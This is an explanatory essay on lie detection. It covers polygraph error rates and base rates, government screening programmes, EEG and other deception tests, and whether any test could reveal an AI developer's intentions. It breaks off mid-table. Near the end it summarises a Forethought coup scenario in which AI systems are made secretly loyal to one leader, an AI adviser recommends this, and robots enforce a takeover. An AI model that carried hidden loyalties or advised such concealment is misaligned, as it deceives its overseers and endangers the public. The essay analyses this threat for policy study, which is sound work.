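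### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

In its 2003 review of the polygraph, commissioned by the US Department of Energy, the National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, with a polygraph that had an "accuracy index" of 0.90. This means that if you picked one spy and one loyal employee at random, the test would rate the spy as more deceptive 90% of the time. That figure was generous, since the Council found a median index of 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory data and thought that laboratory studies overstated the polygraph's accuracy in real use.

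The examiner still has to decide how strong a reaction counts as a failure. The review compared a "suspicious" threshold, which fails people readily, with a "friendly" one, which fails very few.

| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
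| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

With the suspicious threshold, investigators would have to look into about 200 loyal employees for every spy they found. With the friendly one, the test is right about more than 99.5% of the staff, but most of the spies pass and keep their jobs. Passing is then only weak evidence of loyalty, because it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 0.1% to 0.08%.

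Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The National Research Council concluded that any polygraph programme in which very few people fail must be missing most of the deceptive people it tests, even if none of them uses countermeasures. It named the programmes of the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the FBI as examples.

### Screening an AI company

Suppose an AI company gives a lie test to all 1,000 of its staff, five of whom have harmful aims, such as stealing a model for a foreign government. This example ignores the legal limits on lie testing by private employers. The first column below uses the Defense Department's estimate for the polygraph, a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 92%. The second uses 90% for both, which would be remarkable for any lie test outside a laboratory.

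| | 59% sensitivity, 92% specificity | 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty staff caught | About 3 | 4 or 5 |
| Guilty staff who pass | About 2 | 0 or 1 |
| Innocent staff flagged | About 80 | About 100 |
| Chance that a flagged person is guilty | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Chance that a cleared person is guilty | 0.22% | 0.06% |

The better test catches more of the guilty, but failing it is hardly more informative than failing the weaker one. About 96 of every 100 people it flags are innocent.

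A test with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.5% for even half of its flags to be right. To be 95% confident that a test was that specific, researchers would have to test more than 600 honest people without a false alarm. Most fMRI lie-detection studies have had only a few dozen participants.

Nobody knows how many people at any AI company have harmful aims, and the results depend heavily on that number. If there were 50 instead of five, about a third of the people flagged by the better test would be guilty. If there were none, the test would still flag 100 people. The company couldn't tell from the number of failures alone whether it had five such people or none, because 104 failures and 100 failures look much the same.

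### Testing one leader

The problem is less severe when outsiders already have some reason to suspect a particular person. An observer might think there is a 10% chance that the head of an AI company plans to use its technology to seize power, which is 20 times the base rate in the invented company.

Odds are the easiest way to calculate how much a test result should change this suspicion. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. If the leader passes, the observer multiplies the odds by (1 − *s*)/*c*, the share of guilty people who pass divided by the share of innocent people who pass. With the polygraph estimate, this ratio is 0.41/0.92, or about 0.45, so the odds fall to roughly 1 to 20 and the chance to about 5%.

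| Test | Chance of guilt after a pass | Chance of guilt after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 59% sensitivity, 92% specificity | 5% | 45% |
| 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 1% | 50% |
| 33% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 8% | 27% |

In the second row, a pass is valuable evidence. If a test really caught nine in ten guilty leaders, passing it would lower the observer's suspicion from 10% to about 1%.

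The third row covers a leader who has prepared for the test. It sets sensitivity at a third, about the level to which accuracy fell in the Harvard birthday experiment. A pass then lowers suspicion only from 10% to 8%, or from 50% to 43% for a rival who began more suspicious. For a guilty leader, this row is probably the most realistic of the three.

Even with the better test, a leader who failed would be as likely to be innocent as guilty. Failing would therefore be a weak reason to remove someone from a job, but a board that knew the result would struggle to ignore it.

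### Why retesting helps so little

One remedy is to test people again and act only if they keep failing. This would work very well if chance alone caused the errors. Of the 100 innocent people in the company who fail the better test, only about 10 would fail a second time, and one would fail a third.

But some causes of error persist from one test to the next. A person who fails because accusations frighten her will probably be frightened again. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may react to a polygraph test as liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. Being believed guilty is a particular problem for retesting, because someone who has failed once knows that she is under suspicion.

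Suppose four-fifths of the better test's errors come from something lasting about the person and the rest come from chance. The table compares this case with one where all the errors are random.

| | Guilty staff who fail every time | Innocent staff who fail every time | Chance that someone who fails every time is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% |
| Two tests, random errors | 4.1 | 10 | 29% |
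| Three tests, random errors | 3.6 | 1 | 79% |
| Two tests, most errors repeat | 4.4 | 80 | 5% |
| Three tests, most errors repeat | 4.3 | 80 | 5% |

When most errors repeat, the second test clears only the 20 or so innocent people who failed by bad luck, and the third clears almost no one else. A second pass should also provide little reassurance, because a leader who has learned to beat a test will presumably beat it again.

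Nobody has measured what share of fMRI lie-detection errors would recur if the same people were retested. A person's scans vary a good deal between visits, which suggests that chance causes some of the errors, and retesting would reduce those.

Doctors have the same problem when they screen for a rare disease. They usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, which may be too expensive or unpleasant to give to everyone. The National Research Council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. It therefore advised agencies that insist on screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, and never as grounds for action against an employee.

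### How accurate is polygraph screening?

The worked examples use error rates from studies in which people lied about a particular event. Screening is harder, and almost nobody has measured how well it works.

The National Research Council used 57 studies to estimate the polygraph's accuracy. All of them involved specific incidents, usually mock crimes, although four followed the incident with more general questions of the kind that screeners ask. Most of the relevant research fell below the quality American science agencies normally require for funding. The council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents, given to people untrained in countermeasures, can tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". It found only one field study that bore directly on screening job applicants, and that study was flawed.

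The review gave good reasons to expect worse results from screening. An examiner investigating a theft can ask whether the suspect took the file home yesterday, but a screener has to ask something vaguer, such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An employee who once said slightly too much at a dinner may not know whether the honest answer is yes. Two people with the same minor lapse may understand the question differently and react differently, although neither is a spy.

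Screening job applicants adds another step, because the employer wants to predict what they will do later. An agency might ask about past drug use to judge whether someone will leak secrets. The National Research Council looked for a plausible theory connecting the two and didn't find one.

The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, argues that there is no reason to expect polygraphs to be substantially less accurate in screening than in tests about specific incidents, because the machine records the same bodily reactions in both. The association cites 80 research projects since 1980 that it says put polygraph accuracy between 80% and 98%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, but it concedes that most of them studied specific incidents.

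That argument overlooks the vague questions used in screening, which are the main reason to expect lower accuracy. The National Research Council did, however, infer the lower accuracy rather than measure it. Government agencies' own records could have helped settle the matter, but the review found that the agencies didn't collect data in a form that let anyone calculate how often their tests were wrong.

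### The Energy Department's programme

The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, began screening staff by polygraph in March 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets from the laboratories. About 800 people took the first tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. That autumn Congress ordered the department to cover 13,000. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said in December that 800 would be enough, but Congress expanded the programme again the following year.

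Scientists at the laboratories objected throughout. In 2001 Congress told the department to design a new programme that took account of the National Research Council's findings. When those findings appeared, Richardson's successor, Spencer Abraham, at first proposed to keep screening. He argued that the department already used the polygraph as the review advised, as one tool among several and only to trigger further investigation. The chairman and ranking member of the Senate energy committee both criticised the proposal. By September 2003 Abraham's deputy was recommending that the department reduce the number of people screened from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500.

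If 20,000 people were tested at the suspicious threshold in the National Research Council's example, about 3,200 would fail. The department could hardly have investigated that many of its own scientists.

The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) replaced the old polygraph rules. Staff in certain high-risk jobs would still undergo a counterintelligence evaluation every five years, but they would take a polygraph test only for specific reasons, including signs of undisclosed dealings with a foreign power, a particular incident under investigation, a request from another agency, and random selection. According to FCW's *DOE partially yields on mandatory polygraphs for employees* (2006), general testing of job applicants ended on 30 October. The department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people over the next year or so. Its policy also ruled out denying someone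 access to secrets solely because of a polygraph result.

Requiring a reason for the test raises the base rate of wrongdoers among the people tested. If investigators already think there is a 20% chance that someone is hiding contacts with a foreign government, a failed polygraph raises that chance to about 65%, using the Defense Department's error rates. If a randomly chosen employee failed the same test, the chance would still be very low. (The department kept random tests as a deterrent.) The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, still provided for these polygraph examinations in August 2026.

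### Spies who passed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside the Defense Intelligence Agency, passed a polygraph test in 1994 and went on spying until 2001.

The cases of Ames and Montes, which critics of the polygraph often cite, can't show how often the test misses spies. We know about both because investigators eventually caught them in other ways. Nobody can count the spies who passed and were never found, or the would-be spies who failed and never got the job.

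The two cases are consistent with the published error rates. If the polygraph catches 59% of liars and its errors are random, a spy would pass two tests in a row about one time in six, and more often if errors tend to repeat for the same person. Agencies that test thousands of people should expect to clear a few spies, which does little harm as long as they keep looking for spies among the people who passed.

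### The leak hunts of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has greatly expanded the use of the polygraph, mostly to find officials who talk to journalists. In March 2025 the Pentagon began a leak investigation that included polygraph tests (Tiron, 2025, *Pentagon launches probe including polygraphs after Musk visit*). The White House paused the tests that spring after a political appointee complained that he and his team might have to take one.

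By October the Pentagon was considering much wider polygraph testing. *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* (2025), a Washington Post story published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a draft plan for random tests at the Pentagon's headquarters. The plan would have covered more than 5,000 people in the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff, the military's planning and advisory body. Nobody had yet signed or approved it. The Pentagon's chief spokesman declined to answer questions about it, according to Defense One (2025).

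FBI director Kash Patel also ordered polygraphs for more than two dozen current and former members of his security detail, as well as other employees, according to *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (McHardy, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security used polygraphs widely too, and even the acting head of the federal disaster agency reportedly had to take one.

In the summer of 2026, reporters learned that the United States was running short of some munitions during its war with Iran. Loving's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that investigators responded by giving polygraph tests to about 50 officers and civilians on the Joint Staff. People renewing a high-level security clearance routinely take such tests, but The New Indian Express' *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in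 hunt over leaked munitions data* (2026) describes their use on this scale in a leak investigation as rare and perhaps unprecedented.

This leak investigation offered better conditions for a lie test than ordinary screening does. Investigators were asking about a particular leak, and CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reported that very few people had access to the details. But two officials told CBS News that none of the several dozen people tested failed the questions about leaking.

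If that result is accurate, the examiners were probably using something close to the National Research Council's friendly threshold, at which 50 honest people would all pass about 82% of the time. If the test had wrongly failed 8% of honest people on those questions, the chance of all 50 passing would have been less than 2%. But a test at the friendly threshold would miss four guilty people in five, so the clean results are only weak evidence that the leaker was not in the group.

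The Justice Department used the polygraph as a threat in November. Its chief of staff, Jordan Fox, told a meeting of political appointees that one of them was a leaker, gave them 48 hours to confess and warned that those who didn't might face a polygraph, McHardy reports, citing Bloomberg. Such a threat can work even if the test can't detect lies. A spokeswoman defended the warning and said that leaks about investigations could endanger public safety.

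### Deterrence and confessions

The best argument for screening comes from its more careful defenders, who accept that the polygraph is poor at detecting spies. They say that fear of the test deters some people from betraying secrets or applying for the job, and that others admit things to the examiner that they would otherwise have kept quiet.

Screening has had influential supporters. In 2000 a panel of experts convened by the House intelligence committee called the polygraph "an essential element" of the Energy Department's counterintelligence work, though it also said the results were not definitive. In 1983 a congressional research office found that National Security Agency officials who decided on clearances cared more about what people admitted during the test than about the result. The CIA said it had classified research showing that screening worked, but the office did not review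 it. The Energy Department accepted many of the National Research Council's criticisms but considered the polygraph useful enough to keep for some purposes, according to an earlier edition of the congressional report, Congressional Research Service (2006).

Neither benefit is subject to the base-rate problem in the same way. An admission gives investigators something to check, so they don't have to rely on the chart. Someone thinking of selling secrets cares about his own risk of failing, not how many innocent colleagues will fail, and a 59% chance would worry most people.

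The evidence for these benefits is thin, however. The National Research Council found many anecdotes about confessions but no direct scientific evidence of how useful the polygraph was. It thought some deterrent effect was likely because people behave differently when they believe a liar will probably be caught and punished, though this evidence is indirect. A government-funded series of workshops reached a similar conclusion in 2006. The Council also thought random tests probably deter people more than scheduled ones, which is why the Energy Department kept random testing.

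The benefit depends on what people believe about the machine. Psychologists have long questioned people attached to a fake lie detector, a technique they call the bogus pipeline. The review found no evidence that a working polygraph produces more confessions than a fake one. If it doesn't, agencies could get the same admissions with a fake polygraph, as long as people believed it was real.

Agencies gave the review inconsistent accounts of whether they judged the polygraph by the serious violations it uncovered or by admissions of any size. The difference matters because an employee who once took a document home may well admit it under pressure, while a professional spy faces years in prison and has a strong reason to say nothing. Without separate figures for minor and serious violations, a long list of admissions can't show that screening protects important secrets.

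Another problem with deterrence is that a potential spy will fear the test only if failing it has serious consequences, and a fair employer can't punish people for failing when nearly all of them are innocent. If the employer only investigates people who fail, as the National Research Council advises, the strength of the deterrent depends on how likely the investigators are to find something.

Screening can also do harm. In the review, concern that officials would trust the polygraph too much outweighed hope that employees would fear it, because an agency may relax its other precautions once everyone has passed. Brian O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, made a similar point about the Pentagon's tests in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026), calling them more theatre than fact and warning about the certainty they can seem to convey. Screening also frightens people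 who have done nothing wrong. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that there might be "some goodness" in random testing, but thought the real aim of the 2025 plan was to scare staff away from the press. An AI company that tested its employees might similarly frighten those who would otherwise report a safety problem.

Scientists may be the hardest people to deter in this way. The House panel found that many at the weapons laboratories had a "very negative" view of the polygraph, and attributed this partly to their preference for precise, reliable techniques. The National Research Council warned that screening could drive away people with scarce skills. AI researchers are likely to react similarly. They can look up the error rates, work out that a failed test would probably be a false alarm, and take a job with a competitor that doesn't test its staff.

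## Could other brain, body or AI-based tests do better?

An employer who screens a large staff needs a test that almost never fails an innocent person. In principle the concealed information test comes closest, because the examiner can ask more questions to reduce the risk that an innocent person fails by chance. Many recent versions use EEG to look for the P300, a brain wave that follows a rare and meaningful item. Other researchers have tried to detect lies or hidden knowledge from eye movements, voices, faces and written statements. Some software can now turn brain activity into words.

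### EEG tests of hidden knowledge

In *Decoding deception with the P300*, Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner pooled 54 experiments in which people hid their knowledge of a mock crime or of personal details such as their own names. On average, people with hidden knowledge and people without it scored 1.59 standard deviations apart. By the researchers' formula, this means a randomly chosen person with hidden knowledge would score higher than a randomly chosen one without it about 87% of the time. But results varied so much between experiments that a new one could plausibly produce anything from 59% to 98%.

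Even the average may be too high. Of the 54 experiments, 23 had no innocent participants. Researchers often simulate innocent people with random numbers instead, which assumes that a real innocent person has no private reason to react to any item. Ben-Shakhar also reports that one laboratory, Peter Rosenfeld's at Northwestern University, produced 80% of the P300 studies in an earlier analysis.

In 2008, Mertens and Allen, from outside that laboratory, staged a crime in virtual reality and tested participants with EEG. The test caught only 47% of the culprits, and between 11% and 27% of those who used countermeasures, but it didn't flag anyone innocent. Mertens and Allen used the older test format, and Knappe and colleagues found that countermeasures are less effective against Rosenfeld's newer Complex Trial Protocol.

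In 2012 Ben-Shakhar found only two studies of concealed information tests in real investigations, both on Israeli police cases and both using polygraph sensors instead of EEG. The tests wrongly flagged 2% and 5% of innocent suspects, but they missed 42% and 20% of guilty ones. The police asked each suspect only about two questions, and researchers recommend at least five, so a better-run test might miss fewer guilty suspects.

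Suppose a company with five wrongdoers among 1,000 staff used a test that missed 20% of the guilty and flagged 5% of the innocent. It would catch four of the five and wrongly flag about 50 people, half as many as a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity would. But the company could write the test's questions only if it already had a good idea of what the five were hiding.

### A mock terrorist plot

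Meixner and Rosenfeld, in *A mock terrorism application of the P300-based concealed information test* (2011), tried to detect a crime at the planning stage. Twelve Northwestern students played terrorists planning an attack on Houston in July. They read about four kinds of bomb, four places in the city and four dates, chose one of each, and wrote a letter explaining their choices to a superior in the organisation. This took about half an hour, and nobody told them to memorise anything. Another 12 students planned a holiday instead.

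All 24 then took the same EEG test, in three 25-minute rounds. One round showed the names of six cities, another showed six methods of attack and the third showed six months. The correct answers were Houston, bomb and July. Each word appeared for 0.3 seconds, and the student pressed a button at random to acknowledge it. A row of digits followed, and the student pressed one button if the digits were all ones and another if they weren't, which kept them paying attention.

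To score the city round, a computer drew a random sample of the student's responses to "Houston" and another of their responses to the other five cities, and checked which had the larger average P300. It did this 1,000 times and counted how often Houston's was larger. If Houston meant nothing to the student, the count should be about 500. The researchers flagged anyone whose count for the correct items, averaged over the three rounds, was at least 900. All 12 plotters reached that threshold, the lowest with 903, and the highest score among the holiday planners was 690.

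The researchers also analysed the recordings as if they didn't know the plan. In each round, they assumed the item with the largest response was the secret one and compared that response with the second largest.

| Analysis | Plotters flagged | Holiday planners flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct items known, threshold of 900 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Correct items unknown, threshold of 750 | 10 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
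| Correct items unknown, threshold of 900 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Meixner and Rosenfeld reported the first two rows, and the third follows from the individual scores they published. They chose a threshold of 750 because it separated the two groups best in this experiment, and warned that anyone using the test in the field would need to set the threshold beforehand. When they applied the stricter threshold to each round separately, they correctly identified 21 of the plotters' 36 details and raised no false alarms.

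This experiment succeeded, and it is probably the most relevant one for anyone worried about future plans. A terrorist who had worked on a plot for months would know it far better than these students knew theirs, so the response might be larger. But 12 innocent people are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. Even if the true rate were 22%, a group of 12 would produce no false alarms about one time in 20. The researchers also dropped three students because Houston or July already meant something to them. No company paid for the work, but Rosenfeld was testing his own protocol with money from the US government's polygraph academy.

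The test also worked only if the right answer was on the examiner's list. If the plotters had chosen a city that wasn't among the six, the city round would have found nothing. Rosenfeld told Time that in counterterrorism "you'd need to have some chatter and intel" to know what to ask. He and Meixner suggested starting with large regions and narrowing the search step by step, but a mistake at any step would send the examiner to the wrong place. If each step succeeded as often as the single rounds did, three steps in a row would all succeed about one time in five.

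Later results are more mixed. *P300‐Based Memory Detection Applied to a Mock Terrorism Scenario* (2026), from Concordia University, tested 41 students with pictures of an accomplice, a crime scene and a mock bomb. Depending on the picture, the test would rank a guilty student above an innocent one 63% to 94% of the time. Some students tried to suppress their memories, but if anything this made their P300 slightly larger.

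Examiners can also pool the responses of several suspects, since an item that many of them react to is probably part of a shared plan. According to Ben-Shakhar, a reanalysis of three older experiments found that this usually identified the right items, as long as at least two people in the group, and preferably five or more, knew them. Pooling might help uncover a conspiracy inside a company, but not a plan that one leader has kept secret from everyone.

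Because the test detects knowledge rather than guilt, it could also implicate an AI company's safety staff. Their work involves imagining how someone could misuse a model, so they might react to more items on the list than anyone else.

### Brain fingerprinting

Lawrence Farwell invented brain fingerprinting, a commercial version of the EEG test. *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses* (Farwell, Richardson and Richardson, 2012) reported no errors in 76 tests, some on real crimes and some with a $100,000 reward for beating the test. Farwell gave his affiliation as Brainwave Science, a company, and nearly all the published research on the method has involved him.

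*Detection of concealed knowledge via the ERP‐based technique Brain Fingerprinting* (Afzali, Seren‐Grace and colleagues, 2022) describes an independent test in New Zealand, although the researchers leased the equipment from Farwell's company and he trained the testers. The method uses three kinds of item: details only someone involved would know, details the examiner has just explained to everyone, and made-up alternatives. If a person's brain responds to the secret details much as it does to the explained ones, the software classifies that person as knowing about the event. If the response is more like the one to the made-up items, it classifies the person as not knowing, and in between it gives no verdict.

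Students described memorable events from their own lives, such as a car accident, and then took a test about their own event or someone else's. The software was right about 27 of 28 and wrongly flagged the other. It did worse with men on parole for serious crimes. Of the 12 who completed the test, it was right about eight, wrongly flagged one and was inconclusive for three. Three more had to stop because they couldn't control their blinking.

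The student result is impressive, but the testers had first shown the people who knew about an event a list of the correct details, a reminder that a guilty suspect wouldn't get. Participants also had little reason to try to beat the test. Afzali and colleagues concluded that brain fingerprinting was not yet as robust and accurate as earlier articles had claimed, though they thought it had considerable potential in investigations. Brain fingerprinting couldn't screen a workforce for unknown wrongdoing, because the examiner needs several verified details of a particular event.

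### Eyes and voices

Eye tracking needs no electrodes, and an ordinary camera might eventually be enough. In *Concealed information revealed by involuntary eye movements on the fringe of awareness*, participants each chose a "terror target" and spent about 20 minutes learning the person's face, name and home. They then watched images that flashed by almost too fast to see. The researchers identified every participant's target from tiny involuntary eye movements.

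By contrast, the students who stole cheques in the 2026 experiment by Milosavljević and colleagues escaped detection by controlling their gaze. They saw each set of pictures for five seconds, which gave them time to decide where to look. Very brief images may be harder to beat, but that needs testing on people who are trying to beat them. Hajilou and Bowman note that in tests with rapidly flashed images, eye measurements have generally identified individuals less well than EEG. Like the EEG tests, eye tests detect recognition, so they too require a list of possible secrets.

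Voice analysis would suit screening better, because an examiner could apply it to any answer, even over the telephone. Sellers of voice stress software say it detects the strain of lying in a person's voice. In 2007 Kelly Damphousse and colleagues tried two commercial programs on more than 300 people in an Oklahoma jail. They asked about recent drug use and checked the answers with urine tests. The programs caught only about 15% of the people who lied, and overall were about as accurate as a coin toss.

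Software has improved enormously since then, so this doesn't show what a modern voice test could do. The study's method would still work for checking one, because the arrestees chose whether to lie and the urine samples showed who had.

### Faces and written words

*Experimental economics for machine learning* (Bershadskyy, Dinges and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to record people who lie by choice. Each participant rolled a die on camera, then reported the number to an experimenter over a video call. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many euros, and a 6 earned nothing. Participants could lie for money without being told to, and the recording of the roll showed who had. Software trained on their faces distinguished lies from truths with 67% accuracy. The researchers, who work at a university, hope such tools will be released as open source.

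Software has judged written lies with similar accuracy. It was right 67% of the time about whether people had made up their weekend plans, compared with 46% for human judges. Judging statements about plans is closer to judging intentions, but people who invent weekend plans have little in common with an executive who has prepared a cover story with lawyers.

Both programs could screen a whole company cheaply, since they need only a webcam or some text. But suppose a program correctly classified 67% of wrongdoers and 67% of innocent people. In a company with five wrongdoers among 1,000 employees, it would flag about three wrongdoers and 328 innocent people, so a flagged person would have about a 1% chance of being guilty.

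### Turning brain activity into words

In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used fMRI to reconstruct the gist of stories that people heard or silently imagined. Three volunteers first spent about 16 hours each in the scanner listening to stories, to train software to predict how their brains responded to language. For each new scan, a language model generated candidate phrases, the software predicted the brain activity that each would produce in that person, and the decoder kept the phrases whose predictions best matched the scan.

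A decoder trained on other people's brains did barely better than chance. Volunteers could also defeat decoders trained on their own brains by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

Training has since become much quicker. In 2025 Tang and his colleague Alexander Huth adapted a decoder to a new person with about an hour of scanning. The person could watch silent films during the scan instead of listening to stories. As before, the person had to lie still and pay attention, so someone unwilling could spoil the training.

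Implanted electrodes give a much clearer signal. In another 2025 study, a team led from Stanford worked with four people whose paralysis had left them with little or no clear speech and who already had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. The software decoded sentences they only imagined saying, getting up to 74% of the words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. It could sometimes pick up numbers they were counting in their heads, even though they hadn't been told to use inner speech. To protect their privacy, the team made decoding start only when the user thought of a particular phrase.

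So a decoder can now read more than what someone deliberately tries to say. But these volunteers had undergone brain surgery and helped to train the software, and no employer could ask that of its staff. Even a transcript of someone's inner speech wouldn't settle whether he was honest, because people think in words about things they will never do, and a liar who knew about the decoder could silently recite his cover story.

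### The seconds before a lie

In *Cortical oscillations and event‐related brain potentials*, Schnuerch, Schmuck and Gibbons (2024) of the University of Bonn looked for signs that someone is about to lie. They recorded EEG from 44 people who sorted words into furniture and clothing. Before each word, a cross on the screen changed colour to tell participants whether to answer truthfully or falsely. After a "lie" signal, participants' brains showed more of the activity that accompanies attention and preparation, before they had seen the word.

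Only a fifth of the signals called for a lie, and rare signals attract attention whatever they mean. The researchers kept lies rare because people lie less often than they tell the truth. That is reasonable for studying how lying works, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the response was due to lying.

*Brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing* (Setionago, 2026) describes the Bonn group's next experiment, which used personal questions. Each of 32 participants had to lie about one category, such as their address or where they came from, and tell the truth about the others. A word naming the category appeared two and a half seconds before each question. The researchers used the brain activity in that gap to identify which category each person was lying about. They were right for 24 people, wrong for one and couldn't decide on seven.

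Like many of the fMRI experiments, this one used instructed lies and had no honest participants. The "intention" was also a plan, lasting only a few seconds, to give a false answer to the next question, which is very different from a plan to misuse an AI system once it becomes powerful enough.

### Will AI soon produce a reliable lie detector?

The 22 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *When will the first use of accurate lie detection in court case* (2021) estimated that courts would first use accurate lie detection in January 2056, much later than AI's skill at finding patterns might suggest. This is weak evidence, because so few people answered and the question dates from before most of the recent progress in AI.

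Better software can help with noisy signals and with differences between people. EEG varies enough between people that making software work on someone new is its own research field, surveyed in *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026). Kim, Cheon and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network for a difficult version of the concealed information test, in which the items differed little from one another (*Improving Electroencephalogram-Based Deception Detection in Concealed Information Test under Low Stimulus Heterogeneity*). It reached 87% accuracy on people whose recordings were not in its training data, and beat methods that rely on hand-chosen features. Further gains of this kind seem likely.

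But software learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, and the labels for lies are often poor. *Bi-GRU Based Deception Detection using EEG Signals* (Avola, Bilal and colleagues, 2025) reports 97% accuracy on a collection of recordings called Bag-of-Lies. Bershadskyy and colleagues point out that the people in those recordings had no incentive to lie. The same researchers examined six collections used to train lie detectors and found that none met all their standards. The one made from videos of real trials had high stakes, but nobody knew for certain who had lied. Software trained on labels taken from verdicts will learn to predict verdicts, including wrong ones.

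AI has improved fastest on problems where a computer can check the answer, for example by verifying a mathematical proof or running a program. An AI system can practise on millions of these problems and find out each time whether it succeeded. It can't practise judging sincerity this way. A more powerful model trained on volunteers who lie for a few euros will become very good at detecting that kind of lie, but its accuracy there won't show how well it would detect a spy's lies.

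Researchers can collect better examples of lying. The die-rolling experiment would be cheap to repeat with thousands of people, and *An EEG Dataset of Neural Signatures in a Competitive Two-Player Game* contains brain recordings from a card game that rewards bluffing, though from only 24 players. AI might also help by searching old testimony for statements that documents later contradicted. These would be real lies with real stakes, but they would exclude any lie that nobody exposed, so software trained on them would have the fewest examples from the best liars.

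Some people also hope that methods for reading the inner workings of AI models will work on human brains. A few of the ideas may carry over, but researchers can record every number inside an AI model and run it on the same question as often as they like. A brain scanner blurs together the activity of a huge number of cells, and a person who hears the same question twice remembers the first time.

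Better AI would also help liars prepare, because anyone who could download a good webcam lie detector could practise against it without renting a scanner.

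## Can any test reveal what an AI developer intends to do?

No existing test can show what an AI developer will do with power he doesn't have yet. Even a perfect lie detector would show only whether he believed his own answer, and someone who honestly denies wanting to seize power may change his mind when he gets the chance. A lie detector might still help with questions about what he has already done.

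### Who wants to test AI developers

One proposal on internet forums about AI risk is to scan the brains of researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. During the scan, they would answer questions such as "Are you a spy?" and "Would you respect democratic values if AGI gave you great power?" The proposal assumed that brain scans could detect lies with over 99% accuracy, but No Lie MRI had offered 99% only as an estimate for its finished product. Still, the plan doesn't depend on a near-perfect test, because investigators would just look more closely at anyone who seemed suspicious. A more ambitious proposal would require everyone to pass a test for bad intentions and hidden motives before taking any position of power.

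Lie detection also comes up in discussions of arms control. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) considered whether governments could agree to avoid a race to build AI that designs its own, ever more capable successors. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, not the rare materials and large, specialised equipment that nuclear weapons require, so checking an agreement would take "incredibly intrusive monitoring of scientific personnel and computers". Other governments can punish a country that breaks a nuclear treaty, but a country that secretly won the AI race might be too powerful to punish. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) had already compared AI with nuclear weapons, and a reader discussing Shulman's work online credits him with suggesting lie detection to check compliance.

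Recent policy papers are more cautious. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends that governments fund research into lie detection and use it as extra screening when they talk to high-risk researchers and officials who would probably know about a covert project. It acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraph screening to be reliable, although the CIA and the National Security Agency require it for all staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says only that lie detection could strengthen interviews if a more reliable method existed.

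In a much broader effort, the Pentagon wants $30.3 million for an AI lie detector to vet staff and find insider threats, according to *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that declassified slides and earlier official statements describe AI tools for estimating a person's trustworthiness from text, voice and face. When Sternstein asked about critics' concerns, the agency that vets security clearances replied that its current polygraph research did not use large language models or analyse voices or facial expressions. The agency did not address other software in the slides, which was meant to find patterns of "deceptive speech".

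### Why intentions matter

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, is the most detailed account of what these tests are supposed to prevent. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. Forethought argues that advanced AI could replace those people with systems loyal to one leader. It could also give a few executives or officials sole access to superhuman skill in hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Forethought considers the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to stage such a coup. The paper is about systems far more capable than those of April 2025.

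An AI company's chief executive could also build systems that appear to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to him. He might order the company's AI workforce to build this loyalty into the next generation of systems, and each generation would then do the same to its successor. Eventually an army might buy one of those systems without knowing that it was loyal to him.

In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the US government puts Nathan Reeves in charge of its only frontier AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer to him. Later he begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with another country, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

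A lie detector test on the day Reeves took the job would probably have found nothing, because he had no secret plan. Forethought suggests that leaders might not consider seizing power until they see a clear opportunity. By the time Reeves saw one, he controlled systems that could help him avoid the test or ignore the result.

### Four things a test might look for

Questions about intent can concern quite different things, and existing tests are much better suited to some than to others.

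| What the examiner wants to know | Example | What existing tests can do |
|---|---|---|
| A past act | "Have you copied the model to a computer outside the company?" | Sometimes detect a lie about a specific incident, or recognition of its details |
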